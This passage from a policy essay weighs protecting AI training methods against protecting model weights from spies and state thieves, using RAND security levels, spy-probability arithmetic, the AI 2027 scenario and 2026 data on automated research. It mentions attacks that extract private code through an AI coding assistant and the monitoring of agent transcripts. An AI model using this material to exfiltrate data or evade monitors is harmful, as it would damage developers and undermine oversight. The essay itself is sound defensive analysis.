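The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge among staff so that each person knows only what their work requires. At level 2, this depends on managers' judgment. At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments with codewords and access lists. Each compartment gets its own encryption keys at level 4 and its own building and staff at level 5.

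| Level | Attacker | Main requirements for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur with $1,000 | Sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | Professional hacker with $10,000 | Share sensitive research only with those who need it, take security training, go through a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Ten criminals with $1 million, or an insider | Pass background screening, accept spot checks and monitoring for unusual behavior, keep personal devices out of research |
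| 4 | State operation with 100 people and $10 million | Get approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, submit publications for review, accept searches on leaving |
| 5 | State's top-priority operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion | Hold a government clearance or equivalent, never work remotely or discuss insights outside approved areas, accept travel limits, possibly live on site |

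Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of her company's secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of another team sends her a summary of the part she needs.

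At level 3, an employee who isn't cleared for the recipe receives a summary that leaves out the techniques. Someone who is cleared writes it, and a monitored channel records the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the employee's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of those people write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

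In this example, level 2 keeps the recipe out of the chat channel and takes only an extra message or two. The higher levels can stop better attackers, but any follow-up question from Dr. Chen has to go through the whole procedure again.

AI assistants can undermine compartments. If a company lets a coding assistant search all its code, the assistant may suggest lines from a project that the user isn't allowed to see. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from private repositories. At level 4, developers who handle sensitive insights would have to stop using assistants that run on another company's servers. Fortune (2026) reports a similar problem at intelligence agencies, where an assistant needs enough information to do its job, but one trained on all of an agency's secrets might reveal them to an outsider with the right prompt.

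### Insight security starts with weight security

Each security level for insights includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more, so a company that wants level 4 for its insights also has to take the level 4 measures for weights. A company can still protect its weights at a higher level than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

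Under RAND's scheme, isolating weights and containing what staff know overlap, whereas the objection to air gaps depends on their being alternatives. Level 4 for insights includes air-gapped networks for production systems that handle the most sensitive insights. A company that took leaks through people seriously enough to reach that level would therefore be building air gaps anyway.

There is also a practical reason to secure the weights first. Suppose tighter insight security delays the leak of the recipe by four months. In the hypothetical nine-month rebuild, that adds four months to the developer's lead if the weights are safe. If they aren't, the rival steals them and has the model a month later regardless of the delay, so keeping the recipe secret helps only with later models.

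RAND's standard for weights requires a company to keep its weights only on servers from level 2 up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate insights that completely. They define even level 5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND also doesn't estimate what the theft of an insight would be worth, and it leaves each company to decide which level each insight should get. A company can therefore use the work to learn what protection involves, but not to decide whether to pay for it.

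### The chance of at least one spy

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean defined his own security levels for secrets, using the same classes of attacker. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of keeping the corresponding class of attacker below his threshold of a kilobyte of secrets a month. He also estimated how many people would have privileged access at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading American company. Privileged access means authorized access to more than a tenth of the top 20 KB of secrets from the past 30 days. Compromised staff are those actively leaking to the other side, whether as willing spies or under coercion.

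| Date | Privileged staff | Compromised staff | Secrets level | Weights level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In this forecast, secrets are never better protected than weights. The last row is optimistic even by Dean's account, since his text has secrets reaching level 5 in 2028. He expects the number of privileged staff to fall steeply in 2027 because AI systems will be doing much of the research by then and the company will be worried about spies.

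Dean's starting rate of 0.5% is roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised, and the cases are independent:

**chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Rate of compromise | 1,000 people | 200 people | 100 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 39% | 5% |
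| 1% | Almost 100% | 87% | 63% | 10% |

At Dean's starting rate, cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the expected number of spies from five to 0.5, but still leaves a 39% chance of at least one. To be 95% sure of having none, the company could give access to only ten people. If it needs 100 people, its vetting has to lower the rate to about one in 2,000.

Dean also reports a January 2025 poll of ten people at a security workshop. On average, they gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government chose them to avoid this. That is about 0.36% per researcher, so they didn't expect vetting to help much. They gave a 32% chance for a Chinese project.

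The rate could easily be several times too high or too low. It comes from one wartime project and counts only known spies, and historians took decades to identify Oscar Seborer.

### What one spy could pass on

The chance of losing the whole training recipe is lower than the 63% chance of a spy, because most people know only part of it. Dean's definition of privileged access can include someone who sees little more than a tenth of the important material.

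Suppose 200 people work on a recipe, and the company divides both the people and the recipe into five equal compartments. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, there is still a 63% chance of at least one spy among the 200. But the chance of a spy in any particular compartment is 18%, and the chance of at least one in every compartment is about 1 in 5,000.

That last figure is too optimistic, because somebody has to fit the parts together. If ten of the 200 people can see everything, the chance that at least one of those ten is compromised is about 5%, roughly 250 times higher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, but they admit that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A rival might also need only one of the five parts, if its own researchers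 have already worked out the rest.

The calculation also ignores time. If a company catches a spy six months into a two-year project, the rival misses the last 18 months of insights. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, and the rival makes no progress of its own, it will need nearly five times as much compute to get the same result. Compartments can make spies easier to catch, because someone who keeps asking for material from other projects leaves a trail. At level 4, a company would also give staff slightly different versions of its documents, so that a leaked copy identifies the person who received it. These methods work much less well against a spy who only listens and remembers.

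Even an undetected spy may be slow. Someone who can't copy files has to memorize the material and then find a safe way to pass it on, which is harder if they need permission to travel. A delay of a few months matters because it pushes back when the rival can start rebuilding.

Spies are probably not independent of one another either, since one may recruit another, or a foreign service may concentrate on a single company. For the same average rate, this makes a company more likely to have no spies, but a company that has one is more likely to have several.

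All these refinements concern deliberate leaks. Dean's compromised staff don't include engineers who join a competitor or talk too freely at a party, the people RAND's experts worried about most. If 10% of 200 privileged staff changed employers in a year, 20 people would take their knowledge elsewhere, while the expected number of spies is one. Most of the 20 would go to other companies in the same country, so their departures matter more for commercial competition than for competition between states.

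### Slower research against a longer lead

The experts disagreed most about measures that would make research slower or less collaborative. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most of those on either side accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs at a particular company. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most experts from intelligence backgrounds thought these were essential for defending against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

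RAND did not measure how much any level slows research. Levels 1 and 2 should slow it little, since they are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. Level 3 would have a noticeable effect, but its rules are within the range of what defense contractors already do. RAND expects the rules at levels 4 and 5 to reshape the whole organization. Only one of the 20 experts was an AI researcher, so the study is weak evidence of what researchers would tolerate.

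As a rough estimate, if security slows research by a fraction *s*, work that would have taken 24 months takes 24 ÷ (1 − s) months. The 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner considers acceptable adds 2.7 months, and a 30% slowdown adds more than ten. Open-weight developers trail by roughly four to eight months, so a leader that slowed down by 30% could lose its whole lead to rivals that had stolen nothing. A 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it delays the rival by more than 2.7 months.

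That calculation overstates how much the leader's advantage shrinks if the rival depends on the leader's work. A follower that relies on leaked methods and distilled answers has less to copy when the leader slows down, so the gap shrinks by less than the leader's delay. The calculation also undervalues the protection if a stolen insight would have helped the rival with several generations of models. The trading firms Aschenbrenner cites apparently keep short, valuable secrets from competitors without making anyone live on site.

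However, strict rules may cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent. A researcher who resents travel limits and searches can resign and take their knowledge to a competitor with looser rules. If only one company adopts level 4, its domestic competitors also gain an advantage. In Dean's November 2024 workshop poll, 17 of 27 people agreed that no company would successfully adopt level 5 for its weights without both legal pressure and government help. Level 5 for insights includes everything required for weights and more, so companies are even less likely to adopt it voluntarily.

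Levels 2 and 3 therefore look worthwhile for almost any company with valuable methods. A company can start on these levels now, and they should reduce the careless leaks that the experts considered easiest to exploit. The case for levels 4 and 5 depends on how much damage a state could do with the company's next model, which the company may not know until it has trained the model. By then it may be too late to start, because the secure buildings, government accreditation and vetted staff for level 5 can take years to arrange. In the same poll, 15 of 27 people doubted that a government could bring a whole AI project to level 5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defense priority.

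## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

Dean's estimates of spies and security levels are part of a larger forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years of AI almost month by month, with figures for computing power, research speed and China's lag. In this scenario, Chinese spies have spent years collecting the methods of OpenBrain, the leading American company. China still steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027.

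Kokotajlo and his four co-authors extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They still call much of the result guesswork, and they are far less confident about 2027 than about the two years before it. The theft in the scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that a real one would matter. But to write it, they had to work out what a thief who already has the methods gains from the weights, which is the point in dispute.

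### Why China wants the weights as well

Early in 2026, OpenBrain's researchers start using a model called Agent-1, which raises their research speed by 50%. *AI 2027* defines this as making as much progress on algorithms in one week as the company would in a week and a half without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that until then, leaked secrets were the worst that could happen. Now China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1.

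DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is short of chips, so it could learn OpenBrain's methods and still be unable to train as good a model. Its weaker models give its researchers less help, so it falls further behind on methods too. Stealing the weights would break that cycle. Dean expects American companies to improve weight security in 2026 for a similar reason, because a lead in research speed compounds.

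China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal weights, since OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. They wait for Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research speed. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use, so DeepCent can't pay for access and learn from its answers. After the theft, DeepCent needs about a month to get its mixture of chips working almost as efficiently as the Americans' chips, and Agent-2 helps with the software. Russian spies in the story also routinely collect American methods, but these do Russia little good because it has no large AI project.

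| | Before the theft | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's lag | About 6 months | 2 months |
| China's share of the world's AI compute | 12% in mid-2026, almost half of it DeepCent's | 10%, nearly all of it DeepCent's |
| OpenBrain's compute | Twice DeepCent's | Twice DeepCent's |
| OpenBrain's research speed | 3 times normal, with Agent-2 | 25 times normal |
| DeepCent's research speed | Not given | 10 times normal |

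AI 2027 doesn't estimate how far behind DeepCent would have been in August without the theft, so the four-month improvement doesn't measure how much the theft helped. Although OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two, it grows when measured in unaided research, because OpenBrain's research speeds up. At 1.5 times normal speed, the six-month lead in 2026 represents nine months of unaided research. OpenBrain's speed rises from 10 times normal in June 2027 to 25 times in August, so the two-month lead then represents between 20 and 50 months.

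Something like the objection to air gaps comes up later in the story, when a remaining spy passes on the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, but OpenBrain manages to protect the weights. DeepCent has to train its own model with half the compute, and in August it is still working at less than half of OpenBrain's speed. These numbers are part of the forecast, so they show only that AI 2027 expects a leaked design to be a poor substitute for the model.

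### How much lead the theft costs

A small model makes it easier to see what the authors' conclusion depends on. Suppose the complete recipe for the leader's best model has leaked, and the only question is whether the rival also gets the weights. The rival will have an equal model eventually. Stealing the weights gives it one sooner, and it can do faster research in the meantime:

**extra research = c × (m − k) × T**

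Here *m* is the leader's research speed with its best model, as a multiple of its speed without AI. The rival's own models would give a multiple of *k*. Because the rival has less compute, it works at a fraction *c* of the leader's speed even with the same model. *T* is how many months sooner the rival gets the model by stealing it than by rebuilding it. The result is in months of unaided research at the leading company. Dividing it by *m* gives the months of lead lost, because the leader does *m* months of unaided research every month.

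In the table, *c* is 0.5 because Kokotajlo and colleagues describe DeepCent as working at about half OpenBrain's pace. *k* is 1, on the assumption that the rival's own models are no help. *T* is eight months, as in the hypothetical nine-month rebuild.

| Research speed with the model (*m*) | Extra research (months) | Lead lost (months) | Share of new insights that would help as much |
|---|---|---|---|
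| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 33% |

The last column compares the stolen weights with a continuing leak of methods. If a share *f* of the leader's new insights reaches the rival, the leak adds *f × m* months of unaided research each month, while the weights add *c × (m − 1)*. If a tenth of the insights leak, the leak is worth about twice as much as the weights at a multiplier of 1.1, and the two are equal at 1.25. The weights are worth more at 1.5, and over three times as much as the leak at 3.

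These figures cover only the model's use in research. A thief could also use the model for eight months to write software or attack computer networks, and at a multiplier of 1.1, those uses would account for nearly all of the theft's value.

The number of months of lead lost has a limit, however high the multiplier. In this example, a rival with half the leader's speed gains at most four months, though each month contains more research as the multiplier rises. At any multiplier, a rival that learns more than half of the leader's new insights gains more from them than from the weights. Better AI researchers therefore make the weights more valuable, but the methods still need protection.

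The result depends on the thief's compute. With a tenth of the leader's speed instead of half, a thief that steals a model with a multiplier of 3 gains only 1.6 months of extra research. The result also depends on the thief's own models. If they already double its research speed, the 8 months in the bottom row become 4.

Banerjee comes to similar conclusions in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written. He thinks weights reveal little about how to do AI research, and that anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the methods already. But he considers an unreleased model well worth stealing if it multiplies research speed by five, because a lagging country could use it to take the lead. With the table's other assumptions, the formula gives 16 months of extra research for such a model. Banerjee also thinks weights are worth much less if open-weight models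 are only a couple of months behind, which corresponds to a *k* close to *m*.

A stolen model speeds up research on algorithms, but it doesn't supply chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute. If we count both halves, and compute grows at the same rate for both companies, the lead lost at a multiplier of 3 falls from 2.7 months to 2.

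China's decision to wait for Agent-2 makes sense in this model. The gain is proportional to how far the multiplier exceeds 1, so a thief with only one chance gains four times as much from stealing an AI with a multiplier of 3 as from stealing one with a multiplier of 1.5. However, by waiting, China risks security improving before it can steal Agent-2.

### Why China steals only once

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centers. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 TB. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a similar theft would take more than three months with these limits, and they think American intelligence agencies would notice preparations for a bigger operation.

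A second theft would also gain DeepCent very little. DeepCent is two months behind and works at about half of OpenBrain's speed, so it needs about four months to reach OpenBrain's present level. Stealing the model would take about as long, with three months for the theft and another to get the model running.

OpenBrain doesn't fully air-gap its weights because it trains Agent-2 continuously, with a new version every day, and the data centers involved have to exchange weights quickly. Closing every fast connection would be the simplest robust protection, but AI 2027 judges that it would make large transfers impractically slow. OpenBrain keeps these links and adds monitoring and encryption. China does air-gap its main AI site, and American cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft do no serious damage there. Dean expects China to reach the highest level of weight security a few months before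 the United States, partly because American data centers are more spread out.

Critics of the scenario doubt that China would stop at one theft. China still has a spy at OpenBrain until August, and the limits on outgoing data work best if the weights file is very large. If developers get more of their progress from reinforcement learning and less from making models bigger, the file will be smaller and the limits will delay a theft less.

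The security forecast also leaves out distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which needs far less data than copying the model. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would be about 16 GB of plain text, roughly 600 times smaller than Agent-3. A rival would still have to train its own base model, so the omission matters most if reinforcement learning supplies most of a model's ability. The omission may not change the end of the story much, because a company that can stop a kilobyte of secrets from leaking can presumably stop gigabytes of answers too. But Dean doesn't expect OpenBrain to protect its secrets that well before December 2027, and by then China has had most of a year to learn from OpenBrain's models.

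### Weights first, then insights

One position in the debate over the scenario is that weights need protection against a top-priority state operation by the time AI makes research ten times faster. Insights would need the same protection soon afterward, and so would the company's own computers, since an intruder could use the model there without copying it.

The argument for protecting weights first is that a thief can have a stolen model working within about a month, while a stolen method helps only after experiments or another training run. When research runs at ten times normal speed, the formula puts the rival's gain from a stolen model at 36 months of extra research. A leak of insights would help as much only if it included at least 45% of the leader's new ones. The company can't delay protecting its insights for long, however, because at that speed it produces ten months' worth of them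 every month.

Aschenbrenner wanted the opposite order in 2024, with methods protected at once and weights a few years later. The two positions are compatible because he was writing about models that did little to speed up research. They conflict only if the multiplier on research speed is already past the point where weights become more valuable. That point depends on how much is leaking. A multiplier of 1.25 is enough at a company that leaks a tenth of its insights, but it has to reach 3 if the company leaks a third.

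Some security specialists think the whole plan is unrealistic. They doubt anyone can protect a file in daily use against a determined state for two years, and they expect companies to refuse the necessary isolation because it would drive away their customers. The objection is weaker for a model used only in-house. But OpenBrain exchanges weights between data centers every day, which suggests that even an in-house model would be hard to isolate if its training needed more than one site.

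Theft could also arguably calm a race, because a government that has seen its rival's best model no longer has to fear that the rival has something much better. But the stolen model can do AI research, so the government can also use it to build the next one. Arms inspections can reassure both sides about missiles without either side taking the other's. Inspecting models without copying them would give the same reassurance at less risk, if the two sides could agree on how to do it.

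### What has happened so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging them individually gives 75%, but they prefer the lower figure because nearly half of the individual predictions are about compute.

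At 65% of the scenario's pace, the theft would come 34 months after publication instead of 22, in about February 2028. AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In the grading, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

Research speed, which matters most to the theft's value, was further behind. In the scenario, AI raises it to 1.9 times normal by the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. They think this implies much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole, because experiments also have to wait for compute. An earlier trial by the research organization METR found that AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. AI Futures Project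 explains that the scenario came out before that trial and so started from too high an estimate. If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right, the multiplier at the beginning of 2026 was closer to those in the table's first two rows than to Agent-2's.

The scenario did better on China's lag, since its figure of six months for mid-2026 falls within the range of most real estimates.

AI 2027 was less accurate about competition inside the United States. It placed other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the grading puts the leading American companies within two months of one another. A thief could therefore pick whichever company had the weakest security and get a model almost as good as the best. An air gap at one company delays a foreign rival by only a month or two unless the other leading American companies also isolate their weights.

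## Automated research in 2026: whether the weights come to carry the insight

The stolen model in AI 2027 mattered mainly because it could do research. Once real models can do the same, a thief who copies the weights also gets some of the developer's ability to invent new methods. The objection to air gaps assumes that this ability leaves with the staff. Weights could carry it in four ways:

- A thief could run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, and they could rediscover the developer's methods.
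- The model could have memorized the developer's internal code and documents during training.
- The structure of the file could show how the developer designed the model.
- AI systems could discover methods that hardly any staff learn about, which would leave people with less to leak.

Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns models as researchers. The other three possibilities are largely conjecture.

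### How much of the research AI does

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and engineering as automation. This includes both a chatbot that fixes a bug and a system that designs its own successor. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely extreme automation was.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how far automation had gone at the company. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the AI leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of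 Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, which it sorted into a tree of 542 categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's models were therefore rating their own contribution. If they overrate it, 26% is too high, but overrating alone would hardly explain a rise from under 1% in six months. The index also measures how the company does its work, not how fast, and a company can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model much sooner.

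In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below a twofold speedup, and that it considered this estimate more likely too high than too low.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities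 Index, the benchmark behind the estimate, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. One reason it doesn't is that Claude was producing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

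The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the speed-up, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because it includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

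Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the doubling threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. A document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model probably hasn't met it. Anthropic has therefore stopped ruling out a doubling, though it doesn't claim that its current models have achieved one.

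These figures cover all progress, including what comes from larger training runs. Since compute didn't grow any faster than before, methods must have sped up by more than the total did. Suppose compute supplied half of progress at the old pace, as AI 2027 assumes, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling. Then, if *m* is how many times faster methods improve because of AI:

**0.5 + 0.5 × m = 1.8, so m = 2.6**

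METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress gives an *m* between about 1.5 and 4.2. The real multiplier was probably between 1.1 and 1.5 early in 2026, and the stolen model in AI 2027 had a multiplier of 3. Anthropic may therefore have been close to having a model like that by October. But the estimate depends on the even split between compute and methods, which is a guess.

### Three thousand stolen researchers

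Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ord's argument about running costs implies that stealing the weights wouldn't reduce the computing power each agent needs, so a thief with a tenth of the computing power could run about 3,000 agents.

The thief would also need people to direct the agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 includes waiting agents, only about 6,000 were working at any moment, and the thief's tenth would be 600.

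Three thousand agents running around the clock work 504,000 hours a week. At six agent hours per human hour, directing them would take 2,100 people working 40 hours each. A team of 200, roughly the number of DeepSeek researchers whose careers Zegart and Johnston traced, could direct only about 290 agents. This is a low estimate, because Anthropic also runs agents that work without a handler, and a thief could rely on those more heavily. But at the present degree of automation, a small team would probably be limited by how many agents its people could direct before it was limited by chips.

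A written recipe would save the same thief research time. Suppose a model needs a training run the size of Grok 4's, and the developer has 100,000 chips while the thief has 10,000. Suppose also that the developer's 30,000 agents and their handlers took six months to find the methods behind the model. If research speed is proportional to the number of agents, the thief's 3,000 agents would need 60 months. If agents often duplicate one another's work, a tenfold larger group might be only about three times as fast (the square root of 10), and the thief would need 19 months.

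| What the thief wants | From stolen weights | From a written recipe |
|---|---|---|
| A working model of this quality | About 1 month | About 48 months, for the training run alone |
| The methods behind the model | 19 to 60 months, by rediscovery | At once |
| Agents to work on new methods | Up to 3,000, after about a month | None until the thief has trained a model |

This thief gains far more from the weights, because it can't complete the training run in any reasonable time. It could use the recipe to train a smaller model, which would be a weaker researcher. A rival with 100,000 chips of its own could finish the run in 145 days and then run 30,000 agents of its own, so the weights would save it months instead of years.

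The rediscovery figures are only illustrations. I know of no public test in which agents had to find a company's secret methods without help.

The nearest evidence comes from CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. This shows that agents can reproduce a method when they have the files, but it is weaker evidence that they could work one out themselves. If anything, it strengthens the objection to air gaps, because a rival with capable agents could make much better use of a stolen codebase than the groups that rebuilt LLaMA could have.

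Anthropic's agents also still depend on good researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A large rival has people who can decide what the agents should try, but a criminal group probably doesn't, so it would use stolen weights for crime and get little research out of them.

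### What the file itself contains

Language models can repeat passages from their training text. If a developer trained a model on its private code and research notes, someone who stole the weights might be able to extract some of that material. The leading companies generally don't disclose whether they train models this way. Doing so would make a model more useful to their own engineers, but it would also put the code and notes at risk.

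Even in that case, the thief might not get much. An agent that edits a company's code usually reads the files from the company's repository while it works, and copying the weights doesn't copy those files. Training text also has a cutoff date, so a model can't have memorized decisions that its developer made afterward. It might have memorized more of the recipe for the previous model than of its own. Models also produce plausible but false answers, so a thief who asked for a learning rate would have to test the number.

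The idea that model weights store secrets is conjecture, though it resembles the data-poisoning attack that RAND lists. A developer can fairly easily reduce the risk of memorization by leaving its most sensitive documents out of the training data.

There is better evidence that weights reveal design choices. To run a model, a thief has to know how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. In a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3, the weights file also shows how many experts there are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list weights among the places where an insight can be embedded, but they don't say which insights someone could recover.

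The file reveals much less about how the developer produced the numbers in it. Simple inspection wouldn't reveal the mixture of training data, the order of the training stages, the rewards used in reinforcement learning or the experiments that failed, though these may leave traces. For example, LLaMA's weights were already circulating when the RedPajama team had to guess how Meta had selected its web text. The team may not have tried to infer this from the weights, so the case doesn't prove that it was impossible.

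The weights would therefore give a thief the architecture, but a former employee or a stolen codebase would be a better source for the rest of the recipe.

### Methods that few people know

The last possibility is that agents discover most new methods and nobody studies the results closely, so a departing engineer has less to tell a rival. The weights would then make up a larger part of what is worth stealing, even though they contained nothing new.

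Agents produce more than people can read. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 to humans. The software looks for dangerous behavior, not discoveries, but these figures are a rough indication of how little of the agents' work people see. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, each engineer was submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. An engineer approving that many changes may know that one worked without knowing why.

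Anthropic's headcount, however, tripled in a year, and technical hiring grew even as the share of junior hires fell from 27% to 9%. Dean doesn't expect the number of people with access to a leading company's secrets to fall until 2027, so this growth is consistent with his forecast but doesn't show whether the fall will happen.

Another problem with the mechanism is that an agent's weights don't change when it makes a discovery. The agent records the result in an experiment log, in its code and in a summary for the person supervising it. A thief who wants the discovery would do better to steal those records, because no model's weights will contain it unless the developer trains a later model on it. Staff can read the same records. At AL4, by definition, somebody supervises the work, and a spy who couldn't follow a long log could ask an agent to explain it.

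This kind of automation is therefore a stronger reason to isolate the whole research system, including its code and logs, than to isolate the weights alone. If staff can still read and remember the summaries, an air gap around the weights does not protect the part of the discovery that is easiest to leak.

METR's assessment is some evidence that people can still learn and pass on the methods that matter. Anthropic, which had the right to remove private information from the published version, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap.

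If so, outsiders had learned enough in eleven weeks to write down something useful to a rival. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had commercial reasons for secrecy, so the material may have been less useful than the deletions suggest. Still, Anthropic would have had little to delete if its insights had existed only in its weights.

### Rivals with agents of their own

Rivals also have research agents, which shorten reproduction time. Suppose a nine-month rebuild consists of four months of engineering and a five-month training run. If the rival's agents double the speed of its engineering, the rebuild takes seven months. If the rival would need a month to put stolen weights to use, isolation extends the lead by six months instead of eight. The training run still takes five months, so agents can't shorten the rebuild below that unless they also find a way to train the model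 with less compute.

Methods that a rival can partly infer from a product would also spread faster. DeepSeek needed about four months after o1-preview to release a comparable model. A company whose agents doubled its research speed might need only two, although it would still have to wait for chips to run experiments on large models.

The rival's own agents also reduce what it gains from theft, but not by much at present. The best open-weight models trail by roughly four to eight months. If the rival's models in October 2026 sped up its research as much as the leader's did early in the year, its multiplier would be between 1.1 and 1.5. Stealing a model with a multiplier of 2.6 would then raise the rival's multiplier by 1.1 to 1.5, before allowing for its smaller supply of chips. The gain would be 1.6 if its own models were no help at all, so the theft would keep about 70% to 95% of its value,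 because even a short lag in models can mean a large difference in research speed when that speed is rising quickly.

For the same reason, a stolen model goes out of date quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A thief who copied the July model would have been two models behind by the end of October. Employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled since Mythos 5, a few months earlier. These estimates are poor evidence of the size of the gain, but they suggest that staff noticed the difference between one model and the next.

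A research model probably loses less of its value with age than a chatbot does. A company selling chatbot access loses customers when a better chatbot comes out, but a thief can keep using an old research model to improve its own methods, and perhaps to build a replacement. How much the thief gains depends on how many chips it has, since the replacement also has to be trained.

### The point at which the argument reverses

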